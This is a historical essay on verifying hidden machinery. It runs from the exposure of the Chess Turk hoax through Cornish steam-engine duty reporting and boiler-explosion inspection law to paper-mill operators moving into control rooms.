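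Poe complained that Willis had merely shown how the trick might be done, when there could be countless other ways to do it. The objection is good, but it applies equally to Poe, who also put the player inside the figure. This mistake led him to misinterpret several things he observed. He thought the six candles on the Turk's chest were there to let the man see through gauze, whereas Pollin, following a modern historian of the machine, explains that they masked the smell of wax burning inside. Poe's final argument was that the Turk played left-handed so that the man could reach across his own chest with his right hand and work the machinery in the shoulder. In fact, the man moved the arm with a pantograph.

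Poe describes an experiment in one of his observations. The opponent sat at a separate table, and Maelzel copied the moves between the two boards. Poe says that the Turk's shoulder stirred about two seconds before its arm moved, and that if the opponent took back his move then, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had not yet changed anything on the Turk's board. Poe inferred that someone inside was watching the opponent's table. The test is well designed, but the hidden player could not see that table, so either something else stopped the arm or Poe had not seen what he described.

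Poe's argument about the doors was much better. Willis had said that Maelzel never varied his routine. Poe noticed that he did vary it, sometimes opening the drawer first, but never in a way that would have exposed a man moving between the compartments. Maelzel never opened the back of the small cupboard while the large one was open. Even the different order that Mitchell later described follows this rule. This pattern is stronger evidence than a fixed routine, which might be only a showman's habit, because if Maelzel was free to change everything except the steps that would reveal a hidden man, there was probably a man inside.

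Poe also noticed that Schlumberger, who travelled with Maelzel, had no obvious job beyond packing and unpacking. People saw him before and after the show but never during it, and when he fell ill in Richmond the Turk did not play. Poe left readers to infer, correctly, that Schlumberger was hidden inside the machine and playing the games. Poe misjudged Schlumberger's height as about medium, perhaps because of the stoop he also mentions.

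Another good clue, which Pollin's source credits to Poe himself, was that the Turk rolled its eyes and shook its head only when its next move was easy. The maker of a real machine would have timed these gestures for difficult positions, to suggest thought, but a man working the figure by hand would be too busy thinking at those moments to make them.

### Could a machine play chess?

Both sceptics also argued that the Turk could not be a machine because no machine could play chess. Willis held that mechanical movements are limited and uniform, and so cannot adapt to a changing game. Poe compared the Turk with Babbage's calculating engine. He wrote that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before, but in chess no move dictates the next, and the opponent can upset any sequence prepared in advance. He considered this a mathematical demonstration that the Turk was not a machine.

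A chess machine can play without having the whole game worked out beforehand, because it needs only a rule for choosing a reply to the current position. The opponent's move is new data for that rule. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that played a simple endgame with nobody inside, and in 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

Poe's idea of machines led him to other errors. He argued that a true machine would always win, because the principle that let it play could be extended until it beat everyone, but real chess programs played badly for years before they improved. He also took the Turk's irregular pace as evidence against its being a machine, but a program that searches for a move may well take longer over some positions than others.

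The sceptics could have relied on a more modest premise, that nobody in 1769 knew how to build a chess-playing machine. This was true, and automata like the mechanical writer, which followed instructions set in advance, were good evidence for it. But it would not have convinced an admirer of Kempelen, a gifted engineer who also built a speaking machine. *Automaton* describes how its writer caught a travelling showman in Scotland with a fake writing figure, and after that suspected any automaton that seemed to vary its motions according to circumstances. That rule was sensible at the time, but today it would make every chess computer suspect. The key, the doors and Schlumberger's absences are better evidence because they would reveal a man in the box even now that machines can play chess.

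### How the secret came out

In May 1827 two boys in Baltimore saw Schlumberger climb out of the chest after a performance. A local newspaper printed their story, which caused a brief stir, but another newspaper suggested that Maelzel had planted it for publicity, and the show continued. In 1834 Jacques Mouret, a former hidden player, sold the secret. The Cornhill Magazine's *The Automaton Chess-Player* reports that the French *Magasin pittoresque* used his information to describe the mechanism in full. Poe, writing two years later, may not have known of that description.

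Maelzel died in 1838, and in 1840 a group of Philadelphians bought the Turk for about $400. One of them spent the summer putting it back together. The owners kept the secret, partly as a joke, until after a fire destroyed the machine in 1854. Mitchell then published the description of the interior, largely from memory. George Allen, a professor who wrote a history of the Turk in America, dismissed some of Mitchell's anecdotes about Napoleon's games against it as apocryphal. Mitchell's account of the mechanism had a stronger basis, because the owners, unlike a paying audience, could open the chest in any order and look as long as they liked. They found no sign that the Turk had ever worked without a person inside.

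## Cornish pumping engines and published performance figures

Unlike the Turk's spectators, the owners of a Cornish mine could open their machine, a steam engine, whenever they liked. But looking inside did not show them how much coal it burned for the work it did, which was their main question. Tin and copper mines flooded unless engines pumped them out, and Cornwall had no coal, so ships brought it from Wales at a high price. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (Pole, 1844) puts the fuel bill of a large early engine at £3,000 a year.

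An owner could not identify a good engine from its coal bill alone, because a deep, wet mine needs more pumping than a shallow one, and the engine's appearance was no better guide. When the engineer John Smeaton worked out the performance of fifteen engines at Newcastle in 1769, the best did more than twice as much work as the worst for the same amount of coal. A buyer could ask around, and Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, invited Cornish owners to ask about his engines wherever they were already working, according to Minor Victorian Writers' *Boulton and Watt (IV.)*. According to Grace's Guide, the manager at Dolcoath mine ordered a Watt engine in 1783 with the same size of cylinder as his old one so that he could compare the two side by side, but few owners would buy a second engine just to assess the first.

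### Duty

Watt devised a measure called duty for comparing engines at different mines. An engine's duty is the number of pounds of water it raises one foot for each bushel of coal it burns. Lifting 1,000 pounds of water 300 feet takes the same work as lifting 3,000 pounds 100 feet, so the measure accounts for differences in depth.

Trelawny's engine at Wheal Vor, a tin mine, shows how the calculation worked. In 1835 it drew water through a 14-inch pump from a depth of 226 fathoms, or 1,356 feet. A pipe of that width holds about 67 pounds of water per foot, so the whole column weighed roughly 90,600 pounds. The published load for January was 103,802 pounds, probably because the engine worked other pumps as well. Each stroke of the pump raised this load by seven and a half feet. The engine made 269,450 strokes that month and burned 3,275 bushels of coal, so its duty was

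103,802 × 7.5 × 269,450 ÷ 3,275 = 64,052,173.

People usually rounded such figures to millions and would have called this a duty of 64 million.

Nobody measured the water pumped, however. The published flow for that year, 342.25 gallons a minute, is exactly the strokes per minute multiplied by 50.11 gallons, the amount the pump would hold if it filled completely each time. An engine with leaking pumps therefore got credit for water that never reached the surface.

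### The locked counter and the indicator

Boulton and Watt needed reliable figures because they charged mines a share of the coal their engines saved. Both sides first had to agree how much coal the old engines used. In 1778 a committee tested two of them at Poldice mine, and Watt, Boulton and four other men signed the result. They calculated that one new engine, at six strokes a minute, would draw as much water as both old ones. If it used less than 14,080 bushels of coal in 61 days, the difference would count as saved.

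The Poldice baseline, equal to a duty of about 7 million, favoured Boulton and Watt because Smeaton had already got 40 to 50 per cent more duty out of the old type of engine. Pole notes that people later criticised them for ignoring his improvements. According to an account that Pole accepts, though no authenticated report supports it, seventeen Watt engines averaged 19.6 million in 1793. Compared with one of Smeaton's improved engines, they saved only about half as much coal as the Poldice baseline implied.

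The next problem was to count the strokes of an engine that ran day and night. Boulton and Watt fixed a locked box to the beam, the rocking lever that connected the piston to the pump rods. Science Museum Group's *Watt's engine counter and framed diagram* describes a pendulum inside the box that swung as the beam rocked, turning a set of wheels. Dials recorded the total in units, tens, hundreds and so on. Mine owners objected that the counter counted a short stroke as a full one. If the beam moved only nine-tenths of its full distance, the engine lifted a tenth less water, but the count still went up by one.

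The counter also did not record what the steam was doing. To measure this, Watt and his assistant John Southern developed the indicator, a small cylinder connected to the engine's cylinder. Inside it, steam pushed a small piston against a spring. A pencil on this piston rose and fell with the pressure, while a card behind it moved back and forth with the engine's main piston. In one complete cycle, the pencil drew a closed loop whose height showed the pressure and whose width showed the main piston's travel.

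Work is force multiplied by distance, so the area inside the loop gives the work the steam did on the piston. The loop's shape helps an engineer find faults. If the line climbs slowly at the start of the stroke, the valve is probably opening late or is too narrow. If the lower line sits too high, the condenser, which turns used steam back into water, is leaving too much pressure behind the piston.

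The diagram also shows expansive working, which was how Cornish engines later saved so much coal. The engineer closes the steam valve early in the stroke and lets the steam already in the cylinder push the piston the rest of the way. On the card, the line is level at first and then curves downwards. Suppose the valve closes after a quarter of the stroke and the pressure then falls in inverse proportion to the steam's volume. Leaving aside the pressure on the far side of the piston, this quarter-cylinder of steam does ¼ × (1 + ln 4), or about 60 per cent, of the work that a full cylinder would do at the original pressure.

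An indicator diagram can also expose a false duty figure, since the pumps cannot do more work on the water than the steam did on the piston. But each diagram covers only one cycle, and the engine at Wheal Vor ran more than 250,000 cycles in a month.

### Lean's Engine Reporter

Boulton and Watt left Cornwall when Watt's patent ran out in 1800, and Pole records that the engines then deteriorated badly. In 1811 a group of mine owners hired Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, to inspect their engines and publish the results every month. A local newspaper printed the first three reports, and from 1812 the reports came out separately as *Lean's Engine Reporter*. Lean died that September, and his sons continued the reports. Partington records in *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* that one of the sons, Thomas, told a parliamentary inquiry into steamboats that nearly all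 the miners in Cornwall employed him to inspect their engines.

For each engine, the Leans printed the duty, the figures they had calculated it from, the dimensions of the cylinder and pumps, and the engineer's name. Readers could redo the arithmetic, but they had to trust the Leans' figures for the number of strokes and the amount of coal burned.

Competing mines had reasons to agree to this. Nuvolari explains in *Data for engineering design* that investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the county. Engineers worked for one mine after another, and a high published duty was good advertising for them. Many also stopped patenting their inventions. Cornwall accounted for over 9 per cent of British steam-engine patents up to 1812 but less than 1 per cent over the next forty years, when its engines were the best in the country.

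The design details mattered because nobody yet had a theory that explained why high-pressure steam saved coal. An engineer who examined a new engine could see what its builder had changed, but could not work out how much the change would help. He could look up the result in the *Reporter*. In the mid-1820s Samuel Grose began insulating the hot parts of engines. He improved the engine at Wheal Towan this way in 1827 and again in 1828. Its duty rose, and engineers throughout the county copied him.

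The rise in duty over these years was very large:

| Year | Engines | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Fifteen at Newcastle, average | 5.6 |
| 1778 | Two old engines at Poldice | 7.0 |
| 1793 | Seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall, average | 19.6 |
| 1814–15 | Mellanear mine, one engine over nine months | 23.2 |
| 1828 | Trelawny's engine, Wheal Vor | 55.0 |
| 1835 | Trelawny's engine, Wheal Vor | 61.9 |
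| Early 1840s | Cornish engines in the *Reporter*, average | over 50 |

Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, which draws partly on his work with Bart Verspagen, finds that the best engines passed 40 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal in the 1810s and 80 million by the late 1820s. Progress slowed after about 1846. He attributes much of the improvement to the sharing of information, and the timing fits. But some of the early improvement must have been recovery from the neglect after 1800. High-pressure steam also arrived in Cornish pumping engines at almost the same time as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, so the dates alone cannot separate the effect of high-pressure steam from that of shared information.

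### A record at Fowey Consols

The most famous figure came from Austen's engine at Fowey Consols, a copper mine. William West designed the engine, which had an 80-inch cylinder and started work in 1834. *Austen's 80-inch pumping engine house on Fowey Consols* reports that it reached a duty of 125,095,713 in a 24-hour trial on 23 October 1835, though Pole dates the trial to 1834. People disputed the result fiercely, and no engine ever repeated it.

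The figure is physically possible. A 94-pound bushel of good coal releases roughly a billion foot-pounds of heat, so the engine would have turned about an eighth of it into useful work, which would have been astonishing in the 1830s. But the figure's nine digits imply far more precision than the measurement could support. If the engine burned about a hundred bushels that day, a mistake of one bushel would have changed the result by more than a million.

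The trial's main weakness was its short length. To get a good result, a mine's staff can clean the boilers beforehand, pick the best coal and put the most careful stokers on duty. Coal already burning when the trial starts also goes uncounted. Trelawny's engine used about 106 bushels a day. If its stokers had started a one-day trial with ten bushels more in the grates than they left at the end, they would have raised the duty by about 10 per cent. Over a month, the same ten bushels would have added only 0.3 per cent. This is a good reason to give more weight to monthly figures, which had reached about 90 million by 1840, but it does not prove that anyone cheated at Fowey Consols.

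### Doubts about the figures

The monthly figures also had problems. Owners paid for the inspections and could leave out a poor engine, which would raise the published average. Missing months could also raise an engine's own average. The 1828 table for Trelawny's engine lists 3,000 bushels of coal for August but no strokes and no duty, and the average for the year covers only the other eleven months. The counter may have broken, or somebody may have preferred not to publish that month's figures. Lean also had competitors, including Browne and Tonkin, and in a Trevithick Society newsletter (2004) a historian of the *Reporter* appealed for surviving copies of their reports. An owner who disliked one reporter's figures may have been able to try another.

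Coal was harder to standardise. A bushel is a measure of volume, so its weight depends on the size of the lumps, and some coal burns hotter. Pole quotes a claim that Watt's engines had reached between 24 and 32 million with good Newcastle or Swansea coal, depending on the coal and the state of the engine, but he doubts it because it disagrees with his other data. The Leans counted a bushel as 94 pounds, and the mines all got their coal from Wales, so comparisons within Cornwall were more reliable than comparisons with London or Manchester.

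When people doubted the reports, the Cornish held special trials to check them. The first was in 1815, and others followed at Consolidated Mines in 1827 and Wheal Towan in 1828. These trials could catch gross errors in the monthly figures, though a short trial had the same weaknesses as the one at Fowey Consols.

Engineers elsewhere were harder to persuade. In 1829 *The Spectator* printed *Steam-Engines in Cornwall*, in which a correspondent supplied a table of Cornish duties and asked why engines outside the county did not do as well. Some readers decided that the Cornish figures must be wrong. In 1838 G. H. Palmer argued in the journal of the Institution of Civil Engineers that they broke the laws of nature. He had used the caloric theory, which treated heat as a kind of fluid, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed 44 million. He wrote that "strong, indeed, should be the evidence"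 that could outweigh such laws. He was right to ask for strong evidence, but the *Reporter* had by then been publishing for 27 years, and his theory was wrong. In 1839 Robert Armstrong, an expert on boilers, called the figures "gross exaggerations" and put the true duty at about 30 million.

Thomas Wicksteed, the engineer of a London waterworks, studied the Cornish engines in Cornwall and recommended one, but the managers hesitated. They installed it in 1838 on condition that it average a duty of 90 million for twelve consecutive months, with a penalty if it fell short. This was a better test because a year was long enough for the boilers to get dirty and the stokers to get careless, and the buyers could watch the engine themselves. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry*, considers Lean's reports a good source for measuring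 how the engines performed.

A Lancashire mill owner could not choose an engine from its duty figure alone, even if the figure was correct. Cotton machinery needed smooth, steady rotation, which an engine could not provide well if it pushed hard at the start of each stroke and weakly at the end. High-pressure boilers also cost more, and the *Reporter* did not list what an engine cost or how likely its boiler was to burst. Nuvolari cites a calculation that in about 1835 a high-pressure engine was worth buying for a mill only where coal cost more than 12 shillings a ton, and Lancashire coal had been cheaper than that since the early 1820s. Mill owners who dismissed the Cornish figures were mistaken about the engines, but they may still have been right to keep their own.

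## Steam boilers and compulsory inspection

High-pressure steam saved Cornish mines a lot of coal, but it also made boilers more likely to burst. James Watt opposed it for that reason, according to a 2021 paper by the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*. Watt sold low-pressure engines, and his rival Richard Trevithick complained that Watt's firm misreported an explosion to the newspapers. But Watt was right about the danger. After his patent expired in 1800, high-pressure boilers spread to factories and steamboats, where explosions killed workers and passengers who had never had a chance to examine the boilers.

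Congress responded in 1838 by making boiler inspection compulsory on steamboats. In *Blood and Steam*, White (2019) describes the steamboat industry as the first that the federal government regulated. British boiler owners organised inspection themselves, and insurance companies in both countries inspected boilers as a business.

### How a boiler fails

A steamboat boiler was an iron cylinder, partly full of water, with a fire under one end. Hot gas from the fire passed beneath the cylinder and then through wide tubes, called flues, that ran through the water. The steam pressed outwards on the cylinder and inwards on the flues.

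The shell bursts when the pressure exceeds

strength of the iron × thickness × strength of the seam ÷ radius,

where the strength of the seam is a fraction of the strength of solid plate. Suppose the shell is 42 inches across and a quarter of an inch thick. Good iron tears at about 55,000 pounds per square inch, and a seam with one row of rivets is about 56 per cent as strong as the plate. The boiler will burst at 55,000 × 0.25 × 0.56 ÷ 21, or about 367 pounds per square inch. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, puts the usual pressure on the western rivers at 175 to 200 pounds, so a new boiler of this size was roughly twice as strong as it needed to be.

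Rust gradually reduces the margin between a boiler's working pressure and the pressure at which it bursts. If rust eats away half the plate, the boiler will burst at about 183 pounds. If it is run at 200 pounds, it will burst before it loses that much plate, on an ordinary day at its ordinary pressure. Years of quiet service are therefore poor evidence that a boiler is safe, since it behaves the same whether it has a large margin left or almost none. The rust is also hard to see, because it forms inside the shell or where the boiler rests on brickwork.

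Low water can destroy even a new boiler. Bernhardt reports that steamboat boilers normally had only an inch of water above the flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. The pump that topped up the water ran off the main engine, so it stopped when the boat stopped at a landing. If passengers then crowded to one side, the boat tilted and water ran from the higher boilers into the lower ones. An uncovered flue soon becomes red-hot and soft, though the boiler looks normal from the outside, and the steam crushes it.

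Bad plate was another hidden weakness. Some manufacturers put false quality stamps on their iron, and some plate was so thin that the sides of the boiler moved in and out as the engine's valves opened and closed.

Boilers explode so violently because of the water in them. At 150 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 366 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 212. When a seam opens, the pressure drops and roughly a sixth of the water turns to steam almost at once, which tears the boiler further apart. The resulting damage can mislead investigators. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* describes a boiler at West Bromwich whose corroded bottom gave way in 1864. Two pieces of its side swung round on an upper seam as if on a hinge, broke off and landed behind the boiler, opposite the side they had come from. Marten, chief engineer of a boiler insurance company, insisted that investigators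 find the first tear, because all the later damage was an effect of the explosion.

By 1866 Marten had collected records of 1,046 explosions and could suggest a cause for 649 of them, though he warned that many of these causes were probably wrong. Worn or corroded boilers accounted for 145, faulty construction or neglected repairs for 125, and the collapse of internal tubes, usually because they were too weak, for 119. These three groups make up 60 per cent of the 649, and in most of these cases a competent inspector could have found the weakness beforehand. Another 137 explosions came from excessive pressure, often because somebody had wedged or overloaded the safety valve, a weighted valve that lets steam out when the pressure gets too high. An inspector could easily miss this if the engineer removed the extra weight before the inspection. Most of the rest came from low water, or from scale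 that kept the water off the plates.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In 1830 American engineers could not agree on why boilers exploded. Some believed hot iron split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited, and witnesses claimed to have seen a blue flame. Others blamed electricity, or thought cold water flashed into steam when it touched overheated metal. Many thought only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. Some held the simpler view that a boiler burst when the steam pressure was more than its iron could bear.

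The Treasury sent investigators, but steamboat owners would not cooperate. One official repeatedly tried to visit a boat in New York harbour in 1831, but the captain was always absent or indisposed. The Treasury also paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* puts the estimated cost at about $1,500 and describes the payment as the first federal money for private research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a physicist and great-grandson of Benjamin Franklin, directed the work.

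The committee built a glass boiler 14 inches long, so that it could watch the water and steam, and an iron one three feet long. Both had thermometers and gauges. The committee found that adding water to overheated steam lowered the pressure, and that adding more water lowered it further. Steam holds little heat for its volume, so the water cooled it. This contradicted the theory that a boiler with too little water filled with overheated steam, and that any water added would instantly turn to steam and burst the shell.

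Red-hot iron in a boiler holds much more heat than overheated steam. Walter Johnson, a chemist on the committee, plunged heated iron into water and found that every nine pounds of it produced about one pound of steam. This is plausible, because nine pounds of iron cooling from a dull red heat gives up about as much heat as it takes to boil away a pound of water. Johnson calculated that when a tilted boat righted itself and water covered the hot flues again, the pressure in a typical boiler could reach 906 pounds per square inch. He did not measure this pressure, and his calculation assumed that a lot of the metal was red-hot. But it meant that low water was still a serious possible cause of explosions, even though the committee had disproved the theory about overheated steam.

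The committee also rejected the hydrogen theory. Hot iron can take oxygen from water and release hydrogen, but the iron keeps the oxygen, so the hydrogen has nothing to burn with.

In an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia, members slowly raised the pressure in boilers until the boilers exploded. The explosions were as destructive as any on the rivers, which showed that a violent explosion did not require a sudden jump in pressure. An engineer therefore could not assume he was safe just because the gauge was rising slowly.

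Other tests concerned the instruments that engineers relied on. Engineers usually judged the water level with gauge cocks, small taps at different heights on the boiler. A tap should let out water if it is below the waterline and steam if it is above. The historian John Burke, quoted in a seafarers' forum thread titled *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, says the committee found that these taps did not show the true level, and that a glass tube was much more reliable if the engineer kept it free of sediment. One person in the thread explains that very hot water turns to steam as it leaves the tap, and that it takes experience to tell this from steam that was already in the boiler.

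The committee also studied fusible alloys, which are mixtures of metals that melt at a low temperature. French law required boilers to have plates or plugs of these alloys, meant to melt and release the steam before the boiler got dangerously hot. But the committee's tests showed that steam pressure squeezed out the more easily melted part of the alloy, leaving metal that melted at a higher temperature. A plug could therefore become useless without looking any different. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a metal tube that would let heat through while shielding it from the pressure.

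Johnson also led a study of the strength of boiler metals. He built a machine that pulled samples of iron, steel and copper apart at different temperatures. His results gave designers measured strengths to work from and confirmed that overheating weakened a boiler's plates.

The Franklin Institute published its report on explosions in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. It found no single cause of the explosions and ruled out several of the more exotic proposed causes. It recommended regular inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Congress did not act at first.

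### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the *Moselle*, one of the fastest steamboats in the country, exploded near Cincinnati. White puts the death toll at 81, while the figures in *Invention & Technology* work out to more than 180. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that summer. It was weak, and a second law replaced most of it in 1852.

| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
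| Inspectors | District judges appointed them, and owners paid them a fee for each inspection | Salaried local inspectors, working under nine supervising inspectors |
| Boiler test | No pressure test; the inspector gave his opinion on whether the boiler was sound | A yearly test with water at one and a half times the working pressure |
| Engineers | Owners had to hire skilled engineers, but nobody licensed them | Inspectors examined and licensed engineers, and could take the licence away |
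| Penalties | Fines for running without a certificate; prison for crew whose negligence killed someone | Also loss of licence, and prosecution for tampering with safety valves or alarms |

Inspectors under the 1838 law had little reason to be strict. They got their fee whether or not the boiler later exploded, and an owner who disliked one inspector's verdict could ask for another. According to Invention & Technology, the law also provided almost no way to stop a boat that had failed inspection.

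The pressure test of 1852 was a proof test, in which a machine is loaded beyond its working limit under supervision before it is used. The inspector filled the boiler with cold water and pumped in more until the boiler reached the test pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding. The inspector could find a weak spot this way without knowing where to look.

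How much protection the pressure test gave depended on how the engineer ran the boiler afterwards. Bernhardt gives the legal limit as 150 pounds, so the test pressure, one and a half times that, would have been 225. If a boiler only just passed, rust had to remove another third of its plate before it would burst at 150 pounds. If the engineer ran it at 200, as many did, a loss of only 11 per cent was enough to burst it. Bernhardt reports that inspectors were satisfied if they could keep boats to 170. The test also used cold water on a boiler at rest, so it could not show whether the engineer would let the water run low.

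In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) collected new figures on explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers. They found that the 1852 Act sharply reduced explosions at first, but the 1838 Act did not. They also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer from the beginning, measured per person-mile (one passenger carried one mile). They suggest that government research, and the publication of its results, may have done more for safety than regulation.

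The long decline partly depends on how it is measured. Bernhardt notes that steamboats grew over these years and carried more people for their size. If a boat carries twice as many passengers on the same boiler, explosions per person-mile fall by half, although the boiler is no safer and an explosion could kill more people. Better boilers probably still account for much of the decline, since builders were using stronger materials and engineers were learning from experience. The Institute's reports gave them sound information at the right time, but it is hard to separate the reports' effect from the lessons of the explosions themselves.

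### The Evans safety guard

Cadwallader Evans of Pittsburgh developed an alarm based on Bache's idea of protecting a fusible alloy from the steam pressure. When the alloy got too hot, it melted and set off the alarm to warn the engineer. Evans completed his final version in 1850, and after the Act of 1852 the Treasury had it installed on hundreds of steamboats.

The guard had some enthusiastic supporters. Captain Thomas Haldeman, who watched the *Knoxville* blow up at New Orleans in December 1850, wanted Congress to make the guard compulsory and offered to stand over a set of boilers that had one. He wrote that earlier on the day of the explosion, the boat's engineer had refused to buy Evans's pamphlet on explosions, saying that he understood his business. Treasury officials thought too many engineers were careless or untrained, and that safety should not depend on them alone. Their argument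 was strongest for low water, because an overheated flue can collapse before the pressure is high enough to lift the safety valve.

Working engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". They resented losing control of their engines to a device, and they suspected that Evans wanted a monopoly. They also objected on safety grounds, because a boat in a strong current might need extra steam at once to avoid hitting the bank or another vessel. Bernhardt writes that far more passengers drowned in such circumstances than died in boiler explosions. Bache had recognised a similar problem with the French plates, which let out all the steam when they melted and could leave a boat drifting towards the shore.

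The alloy also had to melt at very nearly the right temperature. Steam in contact with water is at about 366 degrees Fahrenheit when the pressure is 150 pounds per square inch, and 388 degrees when it is 200. An alloy that melted 20 degrees too low would set off the alarm constantly, and one that melted 20 degrees too high would let the engineer go far over the legal limit without hearing it. Even a perfect guard set for the legal limit would often have gone off at the pressures engineers normally used.

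In response to the engineers' complaints about the alloy, the Treasury paid chemists to improve it, and Bernhardt says that officials even resorted to theft while trying to reformulate it. But the department still required the guard and in 1859 prosecuted an engineer for interfering with one. The engineers rebelled openly that year, and the guard disappeared in the early 1860s. Bernhardt concludes that it apparently did not work well. Officials were right that some engineers were dangerous, but they should have tested the guard thoroughly on working boats before forcing hundreds of crews to use it.

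### Inspectors with money at stake

William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer who made boilers, was the main campaigner for inspection in Britain. Coroners often asked him to explain explosions. According to Electric Scotland's chapter on his work with boilers, this was hard because the people who knew most were usually dead and the owners did not want to admit any fault.

In 1851 Fairbairn suggested keeping registers of boilers and engines, citing the good results of Cornwall's engine reports. At first he was willing to let the government keep the registers. By 1853 he preferred an association of owners, because manufacturers would accept their own inspectors more readily than the state's. In January 1855 he and his allies formally established the society that became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, with 271 members.

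The association regularly inspected its members' boilers and recommended changes, but could not force members to follow its advice. It also promised to pay for up to £300 of damage if a boiler it had approved exploded. In 1874 it had 2,689 boilers under inspection and an income of £5,236, or just under £2 a boiler, so one full payment would have used up a year's income from about 154 boilers.

This gave the association a reason to inspect well that the American inspectors of 1838 did not have. If more careful visits cost a few extra shillings each but prevented enough explosions, the association saved money by paying for them. It could also lose money by approving a bad boiler to please the owner. Insurers also see many boilers and failures, so they can learn which faults are dangerous.

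The incentive has limits. The £300 covered damage to the boiler and other property, not deaths or injuries, so the association's possible loss was much smaller than the harm an explosion could do. An insurer that charges high premiums may also find it cheaper to pay for an occasional explosion than to inspect every boiler thoroughly. The owners of the worst boilers can also stay out of a voluntary scheme. Parliament ordered official inquiries into boiler explosions in 1882 and made regular examination of factory boilers compulsory in 1901.

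Fairbairn also showed inspectors what to look for. In 1858 he reported experiments in which he crushed iron tubes with water pressure and found that long tubes were much weaker than short ones of the same width and thickness. Fitting two stiff rings around a 24-foot flue makes it about three times as strong, because it then behaves like three 8-foot flues. Many owners did not believe this. Marten knew of rows of boilers in which one flue after another had collapsed for lack of rings, and the owners still thought rings unnecessary. One boiler that failed this way, at Burton-on-Trent in 1865, was new and well made, so an inspector who judged it by its workmanship would have passed it.

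In 1866 a boiler exploded at Leicester. It was a plain iron cylinder with a manhole, an opening that let a man climb in to clean it. The jury decided that the steam had broken down into explosive gases, a theory the Franklin Institute had rejected thirty years before. Marten thought that the manhole had weakened the shell, a fault an inspector could have found with simple tools.

A manhole removes metal that helps hold the boiler together, so the remaining plate has to carry its load. The pressure pulls twice as hard around a cylinder as along it, so an oval manhole weakens the shell more if its longer side runs along the boiler. While the boiler was cold and empty, an inspector could have measured the opening, noted its direction and checked whether the maker had put a strong ring around it. He could then have told the owner to strengthen the shell or lower the pressure.

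### Hartford and the boiler code

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, combined inspection and insurance in the United States. *Steam*, a book by a boiler maker, reports that by the start of 1888 the company had inspected 799,582 boilers and found 522,873 defects, or about two defects for every three inspections. These figures, which are the company's own, show that owners often missed faults or put up with them, though not how many of the boilers would have exploded. Inspection was far from universal, and at the end of the century about one American boiler a day was still exploding.

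Boiler makers had no common standard for how strong a boiler should be. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote detailed rules for boilers, and other states began to write different ones. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee to write a single code and adopted the 1914 edition early in 1915. The code had no legal force of its own, but states could write it into law and insurers could require it.

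The code set out which materials and joints makers could use and how to calculate a safe pressure. For new boilers, this was the calculated bursting pressure divided by a safety factor of five. The 42-inch shell described earlier, which would burst at about 367 pounds, could run at only 73 pounds, well under half the pressure common on the western rivers. An inspector no longer had to decide for himself how much strength was enough. He could check a boiler against the rules during construction, while he could still see parts that would later be hidden.

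The large safety factor also allowed for weaknesses that no inspector could see. In the American court case *Erickson v American Steel*, a cast-iron steam pipe blew out even though the company had done the usual tests before starting its plant and the customary inspections afterwards. The iron at the break was spongy, but sound metal covered it on both sides.

The lap seam, in which one plate overlaps the next, had a similar problem. The overlap keeps the shell from being a perfect circle, so the plate bends slightly at the seam whenever the pressure changes. Over many years, this bending can start a crack hidden between the plates. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old farm machinery, warns against assuming that a boiler is safe because it has worked since 1902 and now runs only a few times a year. Each heating from cold can make a crack grow. The magazine says only X-rays or cutting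 a notch in the seam will reliably find such cracks, and that the ASME code therefore bars lap-seam boilers more than 20 years old from high-pressure use.

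## Paper mills and the move to the control room

A boiler inspector could examine a boiler while it was cold and empty, but the people who ran a machine had to keep judging it as it worked. Papermakers did this mainly by touch, sound and sight. In the second half of the twentieth century, mills began to enclose their machines and move the operators into control rooms. There, operators read figures on a screen instead of feeling the paper, and they had to decide whether to believe the figures.

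### Reading a paper machine

The first commercial paper machine started up in 1804 at Frogmore Mill in Hertfordshire, England. The mill is now a working museum, where Krebs, a historian of technology, watched papermakers run a small machine that dates from 1902. His *Memories of a Dying Industry* (2017) combines these observations with interviews about the papermakers' careers.

A paper machine turns watery pulp into a continuous sheet. The pulp flows onto a moving mesh called the wire, where water drains away and suction boxes underneath draw out more. Rollers press the wet sheet, steam-heated cylinders dry it, and it winds onto a reel. If the sheet breaks, production stops.

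The papermakers walked up and down the machine and reached between the hot cylinders to touch the paper. They knew how damp it should feel at each point and that it would turn brittle if it got too dry. Anyone who passed the reel would run a hand over the paper as it wound on. A thin streak in the sheet gradually formed a rope-like pattern that snagged on the palm, and the papermaker adjusted the air feed at that spot.

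Papermakers also listened to the suction boxes, which got louder when the pulp was wetter, and watched the "dry line" on the wire, where the shine of the water ends and the fibres start to show. The line may move forward because more pulp is flowing and the paper is getting heavier, or because somebody has beaten the fibres too much and they are holding more water. Jim Patterson, who runs the mill, told Krebs that the line looks the same in both cases but the machine sounds different. The papermakers therefore had a second sign to go on, which Boyle's spectators lacked when the marble discs stayed together.

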